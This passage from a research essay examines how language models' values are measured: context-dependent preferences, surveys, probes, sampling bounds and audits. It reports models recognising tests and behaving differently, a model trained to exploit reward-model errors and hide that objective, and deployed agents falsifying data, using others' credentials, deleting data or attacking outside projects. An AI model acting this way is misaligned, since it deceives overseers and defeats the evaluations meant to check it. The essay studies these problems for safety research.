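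Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context in both parts of the study, and Llama-3.1-8B was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but this pattern is compatible with the earlier finding that coherence rises with scale. A more capable model may be better both at choosing consistently within a task and at identifying which task it has been given.

### Making a preferred option better

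Even within one context, fitted utilities may be poor predictors of untested choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, point out that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a new park to a new library should still choose the park when the park is better maintained.

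They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. They kept 100 of these seven-step ladders after a series of checks, then compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. For example, a model that chose the seven versions, from worst to best, 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90% of the time would fail because the rate drops from 50% to 48%.

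Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these sequences never fell. Yet when the models compared two steps on the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Their comparisons with other outcomes therefore sometimes conflicted with their own ranking of the steps.

This shows real incoherence, but the test is strict. Each sequence has six steps up, and a single dip means the sequence fails. If the steps were independent and each had a 91.7% chance of not falling, a sequence would pass 0.917⁶ ≈ 59.5% of the time. The average score is therefore what we would expect from a model that gets more than nine in ten steps right. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a steadily rising curve fitted most of the sequences closely.

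The test can also score a model too highly, because a model that ignored improvements altogether would never show a fall and so would get 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices changed unusually little from one step to the next, so its score may partly reflect a lack of response to improvements.

Larger models were not reliably more coherent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. When the models reasoned before answering, these scores rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model better access to evaluations it already has. However, reasoning lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

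### Surveys and dilemmas

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found more stability in a much larger survey, *Do LLMs Have Values?* They asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They asked each question in 625 imagined situations, combining five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. They converted the answers into scores on the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which include power, security, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). They then compared these scores with the answers of about 95,000 people.

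Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that advanced models clustered in a narrow region at the edge of the human range. For 11 of the 21 models in their main table, the answers varied less than those of any national group of people. They conclude that models have a stable core of values, around which their answers fluctuate. The comparison with nations only weakly supports this, because it compares one model's answers with those of many people, and one person who filled in the survey 625 times would presumably also vary less than a whole country.

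Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most across situations, while those for universalism and benevolence hardly changed. Some models also varied much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the most sensitive to context in the study by Trhlik and colleagues, had a spread of 0.453, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a spread of 0.480. The ten other closed models in the table had spreads between 0.065 and 0.221.

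Survey questions rarely force a model to give up one value for another. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used dilemmas that do, such as a proposal for total surveillance to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction. They gave ten models 1,440 questions each, and GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed the values at stake.

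Some versions of the prompt told the model to answer as somebody with a stake in the matter, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value most strongly when its role favoured that value, less strongly with no role, and least strongly when its role favoured the opposing value. This is weak evidence about the model's own values, because an honest person acting these roles would produce the same pattern, but it does show how easily a prompt can determine which values appear in the text.

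When the prompt invited criticism of a value, the models on average evaluated six of the ten values negatively, including power, tradition and achievement. None of the ten models gave self-direction or universalism a negative average. Universalism thus withstood pressure in both this study and the survey, although the researchers applied different kinds of pressure in each.

In an exploratory comparison, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave the same dilemmas to the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which was trained only to predict text, and to a version trained further to follow instructions. Both versions adjusted to assigned roles, so that ability doesn't seem to depend on the further training. They differed when the prompt described an emergency and demanded an immediate choice. The table shows how much the relative priority of some values changed. The underlying scores run from 1 to 6.

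| Value | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

Pressure sharply reduced universalism in the base model but hardly affected it in the tuned one. This is only one pair of models, but if the result holds for others, further training changes which values weaken under pressure, though it does not create the tendency to adapt to context.

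### What the shifts could mean

One interpretation is that models have no standing values, only occurrent evaluations that they produce afresh in each context. Chalmers says something similar about beliefs. When a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, this suggests a false belief, but when its answer depends on the prompt, it seems to make different judgements at different times.

If a model had no standing preferences at all, we would expect its choices to agree little between contexts, and the correlation of 0.96 rules that out. It could still lack them for particular comparisons. For example, a model might always prefer saving a life to receiving $100 but have no standing preference between saving 100 cats and saving 100 dogs. Its choices between cats and dogs should then follow no pattern that carries over to new tasks, and rewording the question might affect them as much as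 changing the task does.

A dispositionalist could answer that the description of the value should include the context, as it includes the request for flattery in the small network's case. A model might be disposed to weigh some considerations more heavily in a vlog than in a news article, just as a person with one set of values can be blunt with friends and tactful at funerals.

The danger is that this description could fit anything. With 50 outcomes and five contexts, one could give each outcome a separate utility in each context, which takes 250 numbers, and call the result a single set of values. The claim says more if a simpler rule works. For example, the utility of outcome o in context c might be

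u(o, c) = v(o) + b(c) · f(o)

where v(o) is the same in every context, f(o) is some known feature of the outcome, such as whether it benefits a poorer region, and b(c) is the weight that the context gives to this feature. This rule needs only 50 + 5 = 55 numbers. It also makes a prediction that could fail: a researcher who estimated b for vlogs from half of the outcomes should be able to predict how the other half would shift. The fact that all five models leaned towards the Global South in vlogs suggests that there are regularities of this kind, but Trhlik and colleagues did not test such a rule.

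A single stable goal in every session, such as pleasing the user, could also explain the shifts. A model with that goal would give a newspaper reader and a Reddit reader different answers, just as a good waiter recommends different dishes to different customers. If this is right, the model's choices should follow its guess about what the user wants. When the user states a wish, the choices should follow that wish, and the task should no longer affect them.

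A tendency to please the user is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the base version of Qwen2.5-32B also adjusted its answers to the role in the prompt. It had been trained to continue text, not to please anyone, and a text in which a security official gives advice usually continues with a defence of security. Further training might add a tendency to please, but much sensitivity to context could exist without it.

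It may also be a mistake to insist on a yes or no answer. If an attitude is a pattern of dispositions, a person can have only part of the pattern. Schwitzgebel calls this an in-between case. Someone who sincerely says that all lives are equal but is reliably less moved by distant deaths neither clearly has that value nor clearly lacks it. Once we have described what the person says, does and feels, there is no further fact to discover about whether they have the value.

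The idea of in-between cases fits the experiments well. Models come close to a full pattern when they rank a life above a small sum of money, but fall well short of one when they rank lives in different regions. However, the idea predicts less than its rivals do. It implies that stability comes in degrees and varies between values, but not which values will be stable or what will change the others. It is best used to report results that the other accounts have to explain. For example, a researcher could say that a model is in between on the relative importance of two regions and still ask whether its guesses about the user are the reason.

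### Separating preferences from guesses about the user

Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. Their main finding, that measured preferences depend on context, is true either way, but the explanation affects what we can conclude about the model's values. A vlog script is in the user's voice, so a model writing one may choose the option it predicts the user would choose, as a ghostwriter does for a client. That choice would not show which option the model itself prefers.

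An experiment could vary the task and the user's wishes independently. Suppose a model chooses outcome A over outcome B 70% of the time in a school essay and 40% of the time in a Reddit post. In each task, some prompts would state that the user favours A, some that the user favours B, and some that the user has no preference. Others would leave out the user's wishes, as in the original study. In a separate copy of each conversation, the researcher would ask the model how likely the user is to favour A. The answers would show what the model infers when the user's wishes are left out, and whether its estimates match those wishes when they are stated.

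The researcher could then fit

log odds of choosing A = a + b·T + g·W

where T is 1 for the Reddit post and 0 for the essay, and W is the model's estimate of the probability that the user favours A. The drop from 70 to 40% is a change of about −1.25 in the log odds. If guesses about the user explain all of it, b will be close to 0, and the two tasks will produce the same choices whenever the user's wishes are the same. If they explain none of it, b will be about −1.25, and the gap will remain even when the user has no preference.

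A large b would not show that the model's own preferences had changed, because the model might be writing what people tend to write on Reddit, whoever the user is. To test this, the researcher could ask the model to make another decision after it finishes the post, such as which of two charities will receive a donation, and tell it that the decision will not appear in the post. The charities would have to match A and B, and the model would need some reason to believe that the donation was real.

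If the model went back to choosing A 70% of the time, the writing task would have masked its preference without changing it. If it stayed at 40%, the conversation would have changed what the model was disposed to choose, at least while the cache held the earlier text. With an open-weight model such as Gemma, researchers could also check whether scores along the preference vector shift with the task. Such a shift would be hard to interpret if the vector tracks the user's preferences as well as the model's.

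## What each view requires of a measurement

Even an experiment that separates a model's preferences from its guesses about the user must use some set of test cases, and the right choice of cases depends on what a value is. Chalmers recalls an older version of this problem, which is how to work out what a complete stranger believes and wants. Donald Davidson let the interpreter use only the stranger's behaviour, while David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the stranger. Researchers who can only prompt a model are in the position of Davidson's interpreter, and those who have its weights are in the position of Lewis's. But even researchers with all the facts need to know which ones matter, and the answer differs across the three views of values.

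### Counting failures

A dispositionalist wants to know how often a model responds in a certain way across a stated distribution of inputs, meaning a set of inputs together with how common each kind is. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model lies to users, and draws n prompts independently from the distribution. If the model lies on a proportion p of all such prompts, the probability of seeing no lies is

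(1 − p)^n

The researcher can then find the p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model tells no lies on 3,000 prompts, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a model that lied more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. Over a billion conversations, a rate of 0.1% would mean a million lies. The model may never lie, but 3,000 prompts can't show that. To lower the limit to one lie in a million conversations, the researcher would need about three million prompts with no lies.

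OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a much larger test than most. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and had the new model, GPT-6 Astra, redo the last turn of each. An automated monitor graded any misconduct from 0 to 4. It flagged 34 cases at level 3, which covers actions a user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged none at level 4, which requires a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent, the formula gives a rate of level-4 flags below about 0.006%, or 55,000 in a billion tasks. The limit on level-4 misconduct itself is higher if the monitor misses cases, and doubles if it catches only half of them.

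### When use differs from the test

The limit holds only for the distribution that the researcher sampled. A coding agent might always admit to failed tests in unhurried work but conceal them in 5% of jobs with a close deadline. If 30 of the 3,000 test jobs have close deadlines, the researcher has a 21% chance of seeing no concealment. A customer with close deadlines on 40% of its jobs would meet concealment in 2% of all its jobs, twenty times the supposed limit. A bigger sample with the same mixture would eventually reveal the problem but would still understate it for this customer. Reporting each kind of job separately works better. With no failures in 30 deadline jobs, the formula gives a limit of about 9.5% for those jobs, which correctly reflects how little the researcher knows about them.

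A single sentence in the prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, the model took malicious actions, such as attacking outside open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more explicitly ruled out internet use, it did so in 2 of 500. Neither figure is the model's "real" rate, because each depends on the prompt. Trhlik and colleagues found shifts between writing tasks and similarly concluded that safety guarantees obtained in one context offer limited assurance in another.

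### When the model recognises the test

A test can match ordinary use in every listed respect and still fail to represent it, because the model may detect that it is being tested. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game.

In the Codex simulation, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%. The tasks were real, but another model had invented the software tools' responses, which may have revealed the simulation. OpenAI also tested whether this awareness explained why GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer level-3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% among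 tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, so stated awareness does not explain it, although unstated awareness might.

GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often in tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. It did so in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. In one simulated task it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had little time for testing.

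If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, only the prompts it doesn't recognise provide information about its behaviour in ordinary use. By the sampling formula, if it recognises half of 3,000 prompts, the upper limit on its misbehaviour rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. If it recognises 99%, only 30 informative prompts are left and the limit is 9.5%. The researcher usually can't tell which 30 they are. OpenAI suggests treating tests that a model recognises much like contaminated ones, whose questions the model has already seen in training.

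The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi expects future versions to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. That forecast is based on a trend across two models, but if it came true, a fixed set of recognisable tests would measure only how models behave when they know they are being tested.

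Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often metagame respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. This may be partly because a model that takes a warning for an artificial obstacle, placed there to see whether it gives up, might push past it. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing them.

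Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found features inside an earlier model that were related to "fake or suspicious content" and active during a staged blackmail scenario. When researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned testing less and, in some cases, misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. If so, the model does have the value it displays in the test, but the test activates that value, which may stay dormant in ordinary use.

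### Reading a state on one input

The occurrent view requires measuring an internal state on a particular input. A probe can do this, but it needs examples labeled with whether the state is present or how strong it is. Researchers cannot directly observe a model valuing honesty, so they use a substitute for the label. Gilg and colleagues used utilities fitted to a model's choices. They tested the probe on separate tasks from an independent round of choices, so that chance features of the first round could not inflate the results.

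The probe also needs a baseline, such as the static word vectors or the text encoder in the earlier experiments. If the probe predicts a model's choices with 90% accuracy and the baseline reaches 89%, the probe may be detecting little more than the topic.

Finally, the researcher has to check that changing the state changes the choice, and may have to do so at a different layer from the one where the state is easiest to read. In Gemma, the probe worked best on unseen material at layer 32, but steering worked only between layers 17 and 26, with its largest effect at layer 23. At layer 32, the probe may therefore be partly detecting a record of an evaluation that has already affected the choice.

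A probe that passes these checks can still give mostly false alarms when the state it detects is rare. Suppose a probe detects 99% of intentions to deceive and gives a false alarm in 1% of other conversations. If one conversation in a thousand involves such an intention, 100,000 conversations will produce 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 9% of the alarms are correct.

A low reading from the probe is even harder to interpret. A good probe for honesty should give a low reading while the model adds two numbers, whatever the model values. On other inputs, a low reading could just mean that the model hasn't noticed that an answer would mislead. To find out whether the model values honesty, the researcher needs inputs that call for it, and so faces the dispositionalist's problem of deciding which inputs to include.

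An internal reading can reveal that a value is close to giving way. In the small network that judged a bad poem, frank criticism scores 2 − 3c and empty praise scores 1, where c measures how far the user has asked for flattery. Criticism leads by 1 at c = 0, but by only 0.1 at c = 0.3. The network chooses honesty both times, so a record of its choices would not show that the second was close, but a record of its scores would show this before any failure occurred.

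### Sampling conversations and roles

If values belong to a persona or a conversation, 3,000 messages are not necessarily 3,000 observations. Messages from one conversation share a history and a cache, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians have a standard approximation for data in clusters:

effective sample ≈ N / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here N is the number of messages, m is the number in each conversation, and r is the correlation between two messages from the same conversation. If 3,000 messages come from 30 conversations of 100 each, and r = 0.5, the effective sample is about 59. A clean result then gives a limit of about 5% instead of 0.1%.

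The researcher also has to state the role, including any system prompt and how the conversation began. A clean result for the default assistant doesn't apply to the same model playing a ruthless negotiator, so covering 20 roles would take 20 samples. It isn't obvious what counts as a separate role. Trhlik and colleagues varied the writing task because it doesn't tell the model to be someone else, as a persona prompt does, but a model writing a vlog script is still speaking for the user.

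OpenAI's method of redoing the last turn suits this view fairly well, since it samples whole conversations at a particular point. But several different models had written the earlier turns, so someone who thinks each conversation has its own agent could object that GPT-6 Astra was finishing what other agents had begun, and that its own earlier replies might have led to different conversations.

### Looking for a hidden objective

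The best way to compare these methods is to give a model a known value and see which ones detect it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate responses during training, by exploiting their errors. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 of these errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit some of the errors, and it also exploited others described only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

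Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed, even though the objective's effects appeared in its answers. Chocolate in a recipe was easy to see, but nothing connected it with an odd habit in a piece of code. A dispositional value may be a pattern across unlike cases, and an observer who doesn't know the pattern can see instances of it without recognizing them.

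A later experiment in the same study bears on the persona view. The researchers had trained the assistant character to keep the secret, but when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, it revealed much of what the assistant concealed. An auditor who sampled only the assistant's replies would have missed this.

Automated auditors have had mixed success. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) reports that an AI agent given the same problem found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations. A separate agent that tried a wide range of prompts found seven of ten behaviours that the researchers had trained into other models.

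*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty. The models did not disclose these behaviours when asked. The auditing agent did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts, and tools that read internal states helped less. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the newer tools tried a far wider range of prompts than a few people could in days.

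*AuditBench* also found that models trained on documents about a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. This suggests a weakness in the original experiment. A model trained on documents about its objective has knowledge of that objective as well as a tendency to pursue it, and a probe or a clever prompt might detect only the knowledge. A model that acquired a value entirely from examples may contain no such description of it.

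Overall, the audits support using behavioural methods to find an unknown value, provided the prompts are varied enough. Internal methods are more useful for suggesting where to look, as Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons before and after training did for an auditor. Training data can also suggest a hypothesis, but a document that rewards flattery shows only what developers tried to teach. The auditor still has to test whether the model learned it.

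When researchers implant values in a model, they also know how many there are to find, which they don't know in an ordinary audit. OpenAI reports that its auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. These behaviours are more important because nobody planted them, but for the same reason nobody knows what fraction of such behaviours the auditors missed.

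### Dating a value's appearance

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can use to study when a value first appeared. Their answer can depend on their method, even if they all study the same change. Suppose the small network scores an option as wh + p, where h is the option's honesty, w is the weight on honesty, and p is how much the option would please the user. Frank criticism scores w, and empty praise scores p. Suppose also that w starts at 0 and training raises it by 0.2 at each checkpoint.

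| Method | First checkpoint at which it registers honesty |
|---|---|
| Probe that can detect a contribution above 0.3 | 2 (w = 0.4) |
| Choice when praise scores 0.5 | 3 (w = 0.6) |
| Choice when praise scores 1 | 6 (w = 1.2) |

The only change at checkpoint 6 was that a steadily growing weight passed 1, but someone who tracked only the hardest choice would report that honesty emerged suddenly there.

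The order can also be reversed. A model might first learn separate rules against fake reviews and false invoices, and only later compute anything these cases share. Its behaviour would then look honest before a probe could find a common state. A probe trained on the final checkpoint can date that state too late, because an earlier checkpoint may have represented the same thing along a different direction. Training a new probe for each checkpoint avoids this problem but may date the state too early, because the probe can pick up information the model has but does not yet use.

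In Berg and Kaiser's experiments with OLMo, representation preceded use: the valence vector hardly changed, while its influence on later choices emerged mainly during preference optimisation. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, dated values by behaviour, using the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took when answering value-laden questions. They found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, generally established these stances, and that later preference optimisation rarely changed them much. The two studies are compatible because they used different models, and because a stance on a political question can settle at one stage while the link between a cached state and a choice forms at another.

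Internal and behavioural measures are often correlated. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model's activations along the direction for a trait, such as sycophancy, and how much the model then displayed that trait. Such directions are therefore useful as an early warning, but a correlation across finished models does not show whether the activations or the behaviour changes first during training.

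Someone who accepts the persona selection model needs to find both when the network could first play an honest character and when that character became the default. Testing each checkpoint with and without a description of the character would show both changes, while testing it only in the default role would show just the later one.

A model's ability to recognise tests makes any record of its behaviour across checkpoints harder to interpret. OpenAI tracks behaviour flagged as misaligned throughout reinforcement learning, the stage in which it rewards a model for good results. Its GPT-6 Astra card reports that the model's reasoning about grading and monitoring increased slightly during this stage, though the amount varied between datasets. Anthropic likewise found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features for suspicious content grew stronger during training.

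Suppose a model consistently misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and 1% of those it does. If recognition rises from 10% to 50% of tests, the observed rate of misbehaviour falls from 9.1% to 5.5%. This would look like a value strengthening, although the model had only become better at spotting tests. Reading the model's reasoning is only a partial safeguard because, as OpenAI warns, thoughts about being tested may stop appearing there in a legible form.

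### Measuring both kinds of state on the same inputs

One study could collect the evidence that each view requires. Researchers would write 500 scenarios in which honesty conflicts with pleasing the user, such as a request for an opinion on a bad poem. They would pair each with a version in which the honest answer is also the welcome one, such as the same request about a good poem. They would then present every scenario to an open-weight model in a fresh conversation, in each of three stated roles: the default assistant, a blunt editor and a flatterer.

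The researchers would first train a probe for honesty on other scenarios, compare it with a text encoder, and confirm that steering along its direction changes the model's choices. They would read the probe at the last token before the model's response, then let the model answer 20 times. The reading is the same for all 20 answers, so they would estimate the probability of honesty from those answers and compare it with the reading. They would then suppress the state and collect 20 more answers. They would also hold back some scenarios taken from real conversations to check whether the results hold outside constructed tests.

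The table sets out how to read the four possible results when honesty and approval conflict.

| Probe reading | Usual answer | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Honest | An active value produces the choice, or merely accompanies it | See whether suppression makes honest answers rarer |
| High | Dishonest | Something outweighs honesty, or the probe tracks only the fact that honesty is relevant | Strengthen the state and see whether honest answers become common |
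| Low | Honest | A narrow rule or another internal state is responsible | Reword the scenario and search for a different direction |
| Low | Dishonest | The value is absent, or the model has not noticed that its answer would mislead | Point out that the answer would mislead, then repeat |

Suppose the probe's readings are high, 90% of the model's answers are honest, and suppressing the active state reduces this to 60%. The state makes a difference, but most of the honesty remains without it. A representationalist should conclude that other states also contribute. A dispositionalist can say that the model values honesty in these conditions and that the researchers have found part of the basis for that value. If suppression has no effect, the model may still have the standing value, but the probe has not found an occurrent value that explains its choices.

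The paired scenarios protect against the simpler mistake of confusing criticism with honesty. A probe that gives high readings for bad poems and low ones for good poems might be detecting criticism. The researchers should therefore include cases in which honesty requires unwelcome praise, such as when a jealous author asks for a harsh review of a rival's excellent poem.

If the readings predict the default assistant's answers but not the flatterer's, the researchers should train a second probe on the flatterer's choices. If that probe succeeds, it would suggest that the model uses different internal states for the two characters. If it also fails, the flatterer's answers may follow from its instructions without any evaluation of honesty that a linear probe can detect.
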